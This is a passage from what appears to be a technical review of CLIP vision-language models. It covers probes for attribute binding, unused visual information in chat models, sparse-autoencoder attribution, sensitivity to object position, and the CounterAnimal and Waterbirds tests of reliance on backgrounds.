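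On real photographs, the correction came close to NegCLIP's accuracy while training 262,000 parameters instead of 151 million. After training on MS-COCO, it raised accuracy from 63% to 69% for attributes and from 63% to 82% for relations. Some of this gain may come from adapting to the style of MS-COCO, because ordinary caption retrieval on that dataset also improved, from 30% to 41%. Training on Conceptual Captions instead gave 68% for attributes and 78% for relations, so most of the gain does not depend on training on MS-COCO. The correction slightly lowered accuracy in classifying single objects.

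### How much a successful probe proves

Linear probes can recover binding from encoders that were never trained to bind, so the probe results do not show that CLIP's training taught its encoders to do so. The same study trained encoders only to list the attributes in a scene, without connecting them to objects. Linear probes still recovered the binding with 66% accuracy from images and 85% from text, far above chance. A follow-up, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), probed an image encoder with random weights. The probe identified whole objects, with the correct combination of properties, 71% of the time, compared with 96% for CLIP. This is possible because a random network mixes its inputs in so many ways that some of the mixtures depend on how the properties are combined.

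A harder test is to detect whether an image with many green balls and red cubes also contains a red ball. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while an untrained encoder stayed at chance, which is better evidence that training contributed something. CLIP also stayed at chance when it matched the images against captions.

Uselis and colleagues then examined what the probes were reading. They found that the embedding of a scene with two objects is close to a sum of two vectors, one for each object:

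$$f(\text{scene})\approx u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue ball}}$$

Averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain an object gave an estimate of that object's vector. Sums of these vectors accounted for up to 92% of the variance in caption embeddings and 84% in image embeddings. Sums of separate vectors for "red", "cube", "blue" and "ball", which cannot express binding, accounted for 84% and 71%. So only about a tenth of the variance depends on how the properties combine. That is enough for a probe to detect the binding, but it can easily have little effect on cosine similarity.

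Removing each set of vectors from the image embeddings confirmed that the property vectors and object vectors have different functions. Subtracting the vectors for single properties reduced probe accuracy for those properties from 94% to 5%, but reduced accuracy for whole objects only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to 2% or less.

CLIP seems to store each combination mostly separately. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its objects, then tested them on combinations left out of the training data. Probes identified the right properties from the predicted embeddings more than 80% of the time in most conditions, but for the image encoder they identified the right objects at most 20% of the time. If the image and text encoders each memorise combinations in their own way, no common rule keeps them aligned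 on new ones. LABCLIP's success is therefore also limited as evidence, since its developers did not set out to test generalisation to unseen combinations.

The contrastive loss does not prevent a model from learning a common rule for binding properties to objects. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of Transformers from scratch on artificial scenes described by lists of symbols. With 2,500 or more possible objects, the models began to recognise unseen combinations of properties after training on about 30% of all combinations. A formula that multiplies the vectors for an object's properties fitted these models' embeddings but not CLIP's. The text inputs named single objects or properties, which probably rewards binding more directly than a caption of the whole scene does.

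### When a linear probe misses the binding

With more objects, linear probes become a poor guide. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured binding in bits. Let O be the list of which objects are present and Z the model's representation. The binding information is

$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before seeing Z and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards. A probe's cross-entropy loss can never be lower than H(O | Z), so subtracting the loss from H(O) gives a lower estimate of the information. A better probe brings the estimate closer to the truth.

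Each test image held 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape, which gave an uncertainty of 39.9 bits. The researchers probed the summary vector of DINOv2, the image-only encoder used to select the MMVP pairs. A linear probe had a loss of 34.2 bits, so it recovered 5.7. Of these, 5.4 bits were about which colours and shapes were present, and 0.3 were about how they were combined. A four-layer network recovered 19.4 bits, including about 14 on the combinations. A quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of numbers in the vector, did almost as well. Using the linear probe alone would have suggested that the vector held practically no information about which colour went with which shape.

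Even the best of these probes recovered less than half of the total. Vision Transformers divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each one, and a probe given all of DINOv2's patch vectors recovered 92%. Much of the binding is therefore present in the network but missing from, or at least unreadable in, the single vector that summarises the image. For CLIP ViT-L/14, Huang and colleagues probed the summary vector together with the average of the patch vectors and recovered 40% to 68% of the information about combinations, depending on the dataset. CLIP keeps a good deal of the binding, but the near-perfect probe results on two objects overstate how much it keeps in a crowded scene.

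### Chat models that leave visual information unused

Multimodal chat models receive CLIP's patch vectors and do not depend on its match with captions, but they can still fail to use information in those vectors. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) connected frozen image encoders to the language model Vicuna through a small trained network, then compared the chat model's answers with answers read directly from the encoder. For instance, to find which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point in another image, the direct method picks the one whose patch vector is most similar to that of the reference point. The table shows accuracy in per cent with CLIP as the encoder.

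| Task | Direct readout | Chat model | Chat model given a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Matching the same point across views | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Which object is closer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Matching parts with the same use | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Matching art styles | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Finding the odd object among several views | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

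On most tasks the chat model did about as well without the photograph as with it. The information still reached the language model, since the same readouts generally worked on its internal vectors, up to the last layer. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned one part of the system at a time, keeping the number of trainable parameters the same. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

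The comparison somewhat favours the direct readout. For the tasks with marked points, the readout is given the location of each point, whereas the chat model must first find the labels in the image. For depth, the readout also includes an extra network that Fu and colleagues trained on the encoder's output. The fine-tuning result suggests that finding the points was part of the difficulty, because the language model's attention to them increased after fine-tuning.

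Interventions on newer models also suggest that they encode information they don't use. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, studied scenes in which an object's size or height in the picture suggests the wrong distance. Models often followed the misleading cue even though probes could recover the correct depth order. Strengthening the model's own depth signal corrected some answers without retraining, which is stronger evidence of unused information than the probe results alone. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy by masking the image to highlight the regions the model had already attended to.

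Models may use some details and not others partly because only some have names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that chat models do much better on things they can name, even when probes find enough information about the things they can't. Teaching a model made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. But the language model is not always the weak point, since it can largely make up for image vectors that carry less context, according to *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025).

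### Splitting an embedding into components

A probe looks for a feature that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder can turn up features that nobody thought to look for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$x=\sum_i a_i v_i+b+\varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction from the dictionary, $a_i$ is how strongly it is active in this image, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is the error. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 30,000 directions for the summary vector in CLIP's last layer, with 64 active per image. They interpreted each direction by looking at the images that activate it most. Many directions have no clear meaning, especially the weakly active ones.

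An active component for "grass" shows that the image encoder registered grass. It does not show that grass affected the match with a particular text. Attribution estimates that effect, by asking how much the similarity y would change if the component were switched off:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

For a text embedding t of length one, and leaving out CLIP's last normalisation and projection, the derivative gives

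$$R_j\approx\frac{a_j}{\|x\|}\Big(v_j\cdot t-y\,\frac{v_j\cdot x}{\|x\|}\Big)$$

The term $v_j\cdot t$ measures how well the component fits the text. A common shortcut called the Logit Lens uses only this term, so a component gets the same score in every image. The full formula also includes how active the component is and what else the embedding contains.

An image might have activations of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.3 for "grass", two directions at right angles, and be compared with a text embedding of (0.8, 0.6). The similarity is 0.95. The attribution is +0.09 for grass and −0.09 for dog, because the image embedding already points further towards "dog" than the text embedding does. Yet removing the dog component would lower the similarity to 0.6. The attribution formula describes small changes, so it can mislead when one component dominates. This matters less with 64 active components. Dreyer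 and colleagues checked the estimates by deleting components, and match scores fell faster when components were deleted in order of attribution than in the order given by the Logit Lens.

### More than 220 failure cases

Dreyer and colleagues used attribution to search for mistakes. For each ImageNet class, they recorded how much each component usually contributes to the match between the class name and images of that class. They then looked for images of other things that also matched the name well, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After inspecting the flagged components by hand, they had over 220 cases of four kinds:

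- words with several meanings, such as "crane"
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- printed text in the image
- objects or backgrounds that often accompany the class

The number counts what a search found and doesn't measure how often CLIP fails. In the first two kinds, the image encoder may have represented the picture well, and the problem is which image features the text embedding matches. Longer class descriptions helped, most of all against printed text.

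Dreyer and colleagues compared matching image embeddings against text with training linear classifiers on those embeddings. Matching did worse with ambiguous words and with text printed in images, but was less prone to errors caused by accompanying objects and backgrounds. A linear classifier can use any feature in the embedding that predicts its labels, including features that matching would have ignored.

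Their study of skin cancer tested whether a classifier relied on one such feature. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings from a CLIP model for skin images and used attribution to find a component for a reddish background that counted against melanoma. When they added red to the images themselves, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9% and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, which confirmed that the classifier relied on the feature. A second classifier, trained with random changes along the red direction, lost only 5 points on melanomas.

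### Keeping components during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove features that the original model had. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original CLIP. After standard fine-tuning, 19% of the original components were still active. Averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original models kept 43%, and penalising changes in the image vectors kept 67%.

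The 19% figure probably exaggerates the loss. After standard fine-tuning, the old dictionary rebuilt the image vectors worse than a constant guess, so it was no longer usable for detecting features. A feature that had moved to a new direction would count as lost, even if a new probe could easily find it.

The new method, SAE-FT, uses the dictionary during training. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in an image's vector since the start of fine-tuning, $\Delta s$ the change in its component activations and W the matrix of dictionary directions. The penalty added to the classification loss is

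$$\lambda_1\|\Delta r-W\Delta s\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\ \mathrm{new}}|s_k|$$

where p is the size of the dictionary and the sum covers components that were inactive for this image in the original model. The first term keeps changes within what the dictionary can describe. The second discourages new components, and since the number of active components is fixed, the model mostly has to adjust the strength of the old ones. To tell a fire engine from a pickup truck, for example, it can give more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint". Morelli and colleagues report that the method matches or exceeds the best earlier ones on ImageNet and its altered versions. By design, it protects features that CLIP already has and does nothing for those it never learned.

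### Objects away from the centre

An object's position can also affect whether CLIP uses it in matching. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of a small object on, beside or under a piece of furniture. The model had to choose a caption that named both things over captions that named only one of them or something else. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was right 94.2% of the time when the small object was on the furniture, near the centre of the picture, and 76.7% when it was elsewhere. For OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.0%. All 17 models tested did worse on objects away from the centre.

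Position alone explains only a small part of this. When Chew and colleagues placed single objects of a fixed size on a textured background, OpenAI's model scored 30.5% with the object at the centre and 26.0% with it near the edge. The average gap across four models was 3.5 points. These images had no furniture in the middle, whereas in the photographs a table or chair competes with the small object. The furniture may have a stronger effect on the result when it is the only thing in the centre.

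Chew and colleagues trace the loss of information about off-centre objects to the last step of the image encoder, where a summary token collects information from the patches. This token attended mostly to the middle of the picture, while other tokens still attended to objects near the edge. They also expressed each image embedding as a sparse mixture of word embeddings. The word "dog" had a clear weight when a dog was in the centre and disappeared from the mixture when the dog was off to the side. But this method finds only what lines up with the text embeddings, and it drops weak contributions, so information about the dog could still be in the embedding in a form that matching doesn't use, as with binding information. A probe trained on the embeddings of such pictures would settle whether it is there.

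Their repair stops the summary token from attending to itself and gives that share of attention to the patches:

$$\tilde A_j=\frac{A_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_k}$$

Across four models, accuracy on off-centre objects in the photographs rose by 8.9 points on average, though by only 0.6 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. In the controlled images, the gap between centre and edge did not change. The formula makes this likely because it scales up every patch by the same factor, so the central ones keep their advantage. The summary token seems to discard useful information from the patches, but the experiment does not show that its bias towards the centre is the main reason.

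### Which claims of neglect hold up

In scenes with two objects, both of CLIP's encoders represent which attribute belongs to which object, but matching does not use this information. The claim that CLIP cannot bind attributes to objects is therefore too strong, and the failure is not feature suppression in the strict sense. In crowded scenes, the evidence suggests that some of this information is also lost when the image encoder condenses the patches into one vector.

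The evidence that an encoder lacks a feature is strongest when flexible readouts have also failed to recover it, as they did for the features that Cai and colleagues left out of captions and for SimCLR's watermarked photographs. If only linear or averaged readouts have failed, the encoder may still contain the feature. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen encoders and compared each result with probes trained on shuffled answers. Even where its probes did no better than those trained on shuffled answers, it concludes only that they recovered little, because they used averaged features and the information may be present in another form.

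For the number codes, the chest X-rays and the MMVP pairs, the evidence does not yet show whether the feature is missing or encoded but unused. The embeddings in an MMVP pair are very similar, but they may still differ enough for a probe to tell them apart.

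## Animals on unusual backgrounds

Polar bears usually appear on snow, so a model can often label a photograph of one correctly from the snow alone. This causes few errors on ordinary test photographs, where the bears are on snow too. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called CounterAnimal to measure how accurate CLIP is when the usual background is missing. CLIP's accuracy fell sharply, but other researchers dispute how much of the fall is due to the backgrounds.

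### Building the test

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people post sightings of plants and animals. Wang and colleagues collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal, removed unclear or mislabelled ones by hand, and labelled the backgrounds of the rest as snow, grass, water, sky and so on. They classified the photographs with a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, using all 1,000 ImageNet class names as options. They kept an animal if accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, and called the background with the highest accuracy common and the one with the lowest unusual. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs on common backgrounds and 5,926 on unusual ones.

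A "common" background is therefore one on which CLIP did well, which is only indirectly related to how often it occurs. To check whether these backgrounds were also more frequent, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B for 44 of the animals and counted the backgrounds in the images returned. The "common" background was more frequent for about four fifths of the animals. The arctic fox was an exception, with 23 images on snow, its "common" background, and 26 on grass.

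Choosing the best and worst backgrounds also exaggerates the difference between them. If an animal has four backgrounds with 150 photographs each, and a model is right half the time regardless of background, chance alone would separate the best from the worst by about 8 points on average. Photographs that are hard for one model are often hard for others, perhaps because the animal is partly hidden, so testing a different model removes only part of this error.

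### Accuracy on common and unusual backgrounds

In the table, accuracy is in per cent and the drop is in percentage points. The last column gives results on a second version of the test, for which Wang and colleagues used a model trained on ImageNet labels to choose the backgrounds.

| Model | Training data | Common | Unusual | Drop | Drop, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the backgrounds) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
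| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNext-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |

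The drop is largest, as expected, for the model used to choose the backgrounds, but it is also substantial for the other CLIP models. Part of the drop depends on the wording of the class descriptions. When Wang and colleagues averaged 80 descriptions of each class instead of using one, the drop for the first model shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

On the original test, models trained on ImageNet labels generally lost less accuracy than CLIP models with similar encoders. Wang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's training does not make a model rely less on misleading features than ordinary supervised training does. In the second version, however, the ImageNet models' drops grew by 5 to 12 points, while those of the CLIP models other than the first hardly changed. The two kinds of model have trouble with different backgrounds. The unusual background for ostriches, for example, is water in the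 original test and rock in the second version. A test built around one kind of model therefore tends to make the other kind look more robust.

Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 24.2 points for the ViT-B/32 and 10.6 for the ViT-bigG/14. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which provides five times as many pairs, reduced the drop by less than two points for both the ViT-B/16 and the ViT-L/14. Carefully filtered data helped more, as the DataComp model shows.

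These improvements may reflect better recognition in general. The ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B was wrong on 27% of photographs with common backgrounds and 51% of those with unusual ones, and the ViT-bigG/14 was wrong on 12% and 23%. For both models, and for the DataComp model, the error rate was about 1.9 times as high on unusual backgrounds. Wang and colleagues adjusted for general accuracy differently, comparing each model's accuracy on unusual backgrounds with the accuracy expected from its results on common ones. By that measure, model size and data quality still helped.

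### Why matching rewards backgrounds

Wang and colleagues explained the drops with the linear loss that Nakada and colleagues had analysed. A simplified version shows the mechanism. Let y be +1 for one animal and −1 for another. Let a be the visual evidence for the animal, with mean y and variance σ², and let b be +1 or −1 for the background, which agrees with y with probability p. The linear solution weights each image feature by its covariance with the caption feature that names the animal. If the caption feature equals a, the match score is

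$$s=(1+\sigma^2)\,a+(2p-1)\,b$$

The model gives weight to the background even if the captions don't mention it, as long as the background correlates with the animal they name.

With σ² = 1 and p = 0.9, the score is 2a + 0.8b. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, the model is right 92% of the time on the usual background and 73% on the unusual one. Ignoring the background would give 84% on both. Since 90% of photographs have the usual background, using the background raises overall accuracy from 84% to 90%. Wang and colleagues proved a theorem for a more extreme case, in which the background is a strong feature and almost always agrees with the animal. In that case, the model misclassifies about half or more of the images on the unusual background.

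They also fine-tuned CLIP on artificial images of nine kinds of object, each shown on its own background colour in 80% of the training images. When the colours changed, training with the matching loss gave no clear advantage over ordinary supervised training. Richer captions can supply a missing feature, but adding the background colour to the captions did not stop the model from linking each object to its usual colour.

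### Cutting out the animal

If backgrounds cause the whole drop on CounterAnimal, removing them should close the gap. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called OCCAM. A segmentation model divides each photograph into objects. For each object, OCCAM replaces everything else with grey, crops the picture to the object and enlarges it. CLIP classifies each cut-out, and the final answer comes from the one OCCAM selects as the main object.

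With cut-outs, CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy gap between common and unusual backgrounds shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to choose each cut-out, picking the one for which CLIP gave the correct class the highest probability. Using the label raises accuracy and would be impossible in practice, but it does not explain the smaller gap. The gap was similar, at 8.8 points, when they instead chose the cut-out on which five CLIP models were most certain, without using the label.

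The remaining 8.5 points can't come from the background, except for any pieces of it that the segmentation left in, so the animals themselves must differ between the groups. This is likely for several of the pairings. An arctic fox is white in winter and brown in summer, so a fox on grass often looks quite different from one on snow. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is usually standing.

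The background may not have caused all of the other 6.5 points. Enlarging each animal to fill the picture also removes differences in size, which may account for some of the change. A control that cropped the photographs the same way but kept the background inside the crop would separate the two effects.

The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that also receives the object's outline. This is weaker evidence against the role of backgrounds, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture. On other tests, Rubinstein and colleagues generally found grey backgrounds more effective than outlines, and they suspect that the background still influences AlphaCLIP somewhat.

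### Tracing errors to image regions

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined individual mistakes in *Concept Regions Matter*. Their method groups similar patches of an image, blocks the encoder's attention to each group in turn, and measures how much the image's match with the text drops. A larger drop means the group mattered more. Using outlines of the animal and the background, they counted an error as background-driven if the regions supporting the wrong answer lay mainly in the background.

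CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones. Only 6.2% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7.3% of those on unusual ones were background-driven. These background-driven errors rose from 2.0% of the photographs in the first group to 3.4% in the second, about a tenth of the overall increase in errors. In about 60% of the errors, the model confused similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and the important regions were on the animal.

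This method probably underestimates the effect of the background. Suppose that for a photograph of a jaguar, the animal contributes 0.21 to the match with "jaguar" and 0.20 to the match with "cheetah", while the grass contributes 0.03 and 0.05. The totals are 0.24 for "jaguar" and 0.25 for "cheetah", so CLIP predicts "cheetah". Because most of the cheetah score comes from the animal, the method counts the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though CLIP would have predicted "jaguar" without the grass.

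A missing background can also cause an error. If snow usually raises the "polar bear" score just enough to exceed another animal's, CLIP may misclassify a polar bear on grass, and the regions supporting the wrong answer will again be on the bear. A count of errors also leaves out correct answers that depend on the background. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel, a bird that CLIP recognised from the surrounding water. Measuring how each region affects the difference between the scores for the right and wrong classes would address the first two problems.

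### Changing one thing at a time

Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, COVAR, to vary the background separately from other factors. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including vehicles as well as animals, and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds. They then altered each of the 33,000 resulting images in 11 ways, for instance by changing the object's size or the viewpoint, for a total of 396,000 images including the unaltered ones.

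Changing the background alone lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The object was meant to stay the same, so this is more direct evidence that background affects accuracy than the drop on CounterAnimal. But the editing model may have distorted some objects, and some of its scenes are unlikely, such as a locomotive in a living room. Regenerating each object on its usual kind of background would show how much the editing itself lowers accuracy.

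Changes in size and viewpoint did further damage. These are some of the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16:

| Change | Accuracy (%) | Share of errors driven by background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2 | 15.6 |
| New background, cropped | 54.8 | 13.1 |
| New background, new viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 |
| New background, object resized | 25.0 | 33.9 |

Changing the viewpoint halved accuracy without making the background much more important, so CLIP has trouble recognising objects from some angles. Resizing the object reduced accuracy by a similar amount but doubled the share of errors driven by the background. An object's size can therefore affect how much CLIP relies on its surroundings, which makes it hard to treat size and background as competing explanations for the results on CounterAnimal.

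Larger models were more accurate on COVAR, but the background still caused a similar share of their errors. For models trained on LAION-2B and tested on new backgrounds, the share was 16.9% for the ViT-L/14 and 17.8% for the ViT-bigG/14. This fits the nearly constant ratio of error rates on CounterAnimal and suggests that larger models make fewer errors of all kinds but don't rely proportionally less on the background.

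### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, an older test, also separates the object from its surroundings. Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water, so the background is unrelated to the bird's pose. Rubinstein and colleagues measured each CLIP model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. A ViT-L/14 scored 83.6% and a ResNet-50 scored 72.9%. Cutting the bird out of its background raised the ResNet-50's score to 92.5%.

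The improvement suggests that the background matters here too, although using the true label to choose the cut-out may account for part of it. The size of the effect may also differ for other classes, because "waterbird" contains the word "water", and a prompt with that word may match a picture of a lake better than a prompt that names a species would.

These experiments support a weaker version of the original claim, that CLIP uses backgrounds as evidence for objects and is less accurate when they are misleading. The drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal doesn't measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, because the animals differ too. *SwordBench* (May 2026) still described the drop as showing that CLIP relies partly on the background, without mentioning these other differences.

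### Robust to new styles, misled by old pairings

CLIP became known for its robustness to distribution shifts, which are differences between training and test data. For example, it does far better than ImageNet models on sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet objects. One suspected reason is that its training data contains images very similar to the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing such images from a set of 200 million LAION pairs until the remaining ones were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training photographs are. The retrained models' largest relative drop in accuracy was 11%, on sketches, and they lost 6% on artistic versions. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

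The variety of the web data is a more likely explanation. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that training on only the natural photographs in ImageNet made no significant difference to accuracy. ImageNet evidently contains too few drawings to teach a model much about them, whereas the web has many drawings with captions. A model that has to match both a photograph and a cartoon of a polar bear to similar captions can't rely on fur texture alone. But the bear may well be on snow in both. Varied data weakens a correlation only if the data includes enough exceptions, which here would be images of polar bears on other backgrounds.

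Relying on the background can even make a model more robust to a change of style. Suppose the test images in the linear example are sketches, where the evidence for the animal is noisier (σ² = 4 instead of 1), but 90% still have the usual background. A model with the same weights as before would be right 74% of the time, compared with 69% for one that used only the animal. If only 10% of the sketches had the usual background, the same model would be right 63% of the time. A model can therefore be accurate on sketches while relying heavily on backgrounds.

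Accuracy on images without the usual cues depends on the classifier as well as the encoder. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) replaced text matching with a linear probe trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP's accuracy then fell more on these images than its accuracy on typical images would predict. The probe had presumably learned correlations specific to ImageNet, which is consistent with Dreyer and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of classifier.

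### Testing remedies with the correlation reversed

Showing that a remedy for neglect improves this kind of robustness would require training models with and without the remedy on data where animals and backgrounds are correlated, then testing them on the opposite pairings. The experiments that introduced CLOOB, implicit feature modification and multistage training did not include such a test. CLOOB might do worse on it, since retrieval can strengthen common but misleading co-occurrences.

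Recovering a neglected feature does not guarantee an improvement. Suppose a remedy makes the evidence for the animal much clearer in the linear example, reducing σ² from 1 to 0.25. The animal alone would now give 98% accuracy. But the model still uses the background, so its accuracy on the unusual background rises only from 73% to 76%, while its accuracy on the usual background rises from 92% to almost 100%. The linear loss exaggerates this effect because it does not give more reliable features more weight. Still, the model has to learn to rely less on the background as well as represent the animal better.

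Some other methods have improved accuracy on misleading backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) modified CLIP to take the largest value of each embedding dimension across the image, so each training update to that dimension affects only one location. They expect the model, called CLIPpy, to learn to rely on the object, because that is what images with similar captions share. They report that the background affected CLIPpy much less on Waterbirds, and that its ImageNet accuracy was almost the same as that of their own CLIP model (45.3% against 46.0%). They also started from an image encoder trained without captions, so taking the largest value may not account for all of the gain.

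Removing the background helps most when the object can be identified. On Waterbirds, OCCAM raised the ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 83.6% to 96.0% when it used the true label to choose the cut-out, but only to 86.8% without the label. OCCAM changes only the input, so neither result shows that the encoder has recovered a neglected feature.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested whether language can make ordinary image classifiers less reliant on misleading cues. In their explicit method, the similarities between image features have to resemble the similarities between descriptions of the classes. Their implicit method passes the image features through a frozen part of a language model before classification. They trained on birds in their usual surroundings and tested on both usual and conflicting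 ones. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Test images | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Landbirds on land | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |

Both methods helped on the conflicting backgrounds, but the models still misclassified about four fifths of the waterbirds on land, far worse than guessing between two classes. The accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and on land did not shrink, because accuracy rose at least as much on water. The results were better on celebrity photographs, where the training data paired women with blonde hair and men with other hair colours. Implicit guidance raised accuracy for women who were not blonde from 27.7% to 53.8% and reduced their gap with blonde women from 64 to 43 points. Language can therefore weaken a misleading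 correlation, but these models did not use CLIP's matching loss.

Researchers have also begun building reversed tests from natural photographs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens. During training, each animal appears on only one background, such as snow for one and grass for the other, and the main test swaps the backgrounds. This design is right for measuring reliance on the background, but ptarmigans, like arctic foxes, are white in winter and brown in summer, so a model that relied entirely on the bird's plumage could also fail the test.

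*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests models on images of four dog breeds, using combinations of breed and background absent from the training data. Zero-shot CLIP did worse than an ordinary classifier in one comparison and best in another. But CLIP had not trained on the dataset's deliberate pairings of breed and background, so a good score shows only that it had not learned those particular correlations. Testing the correlations that CLIP did learn requires knowing how often each object and background occur together in its own training data.
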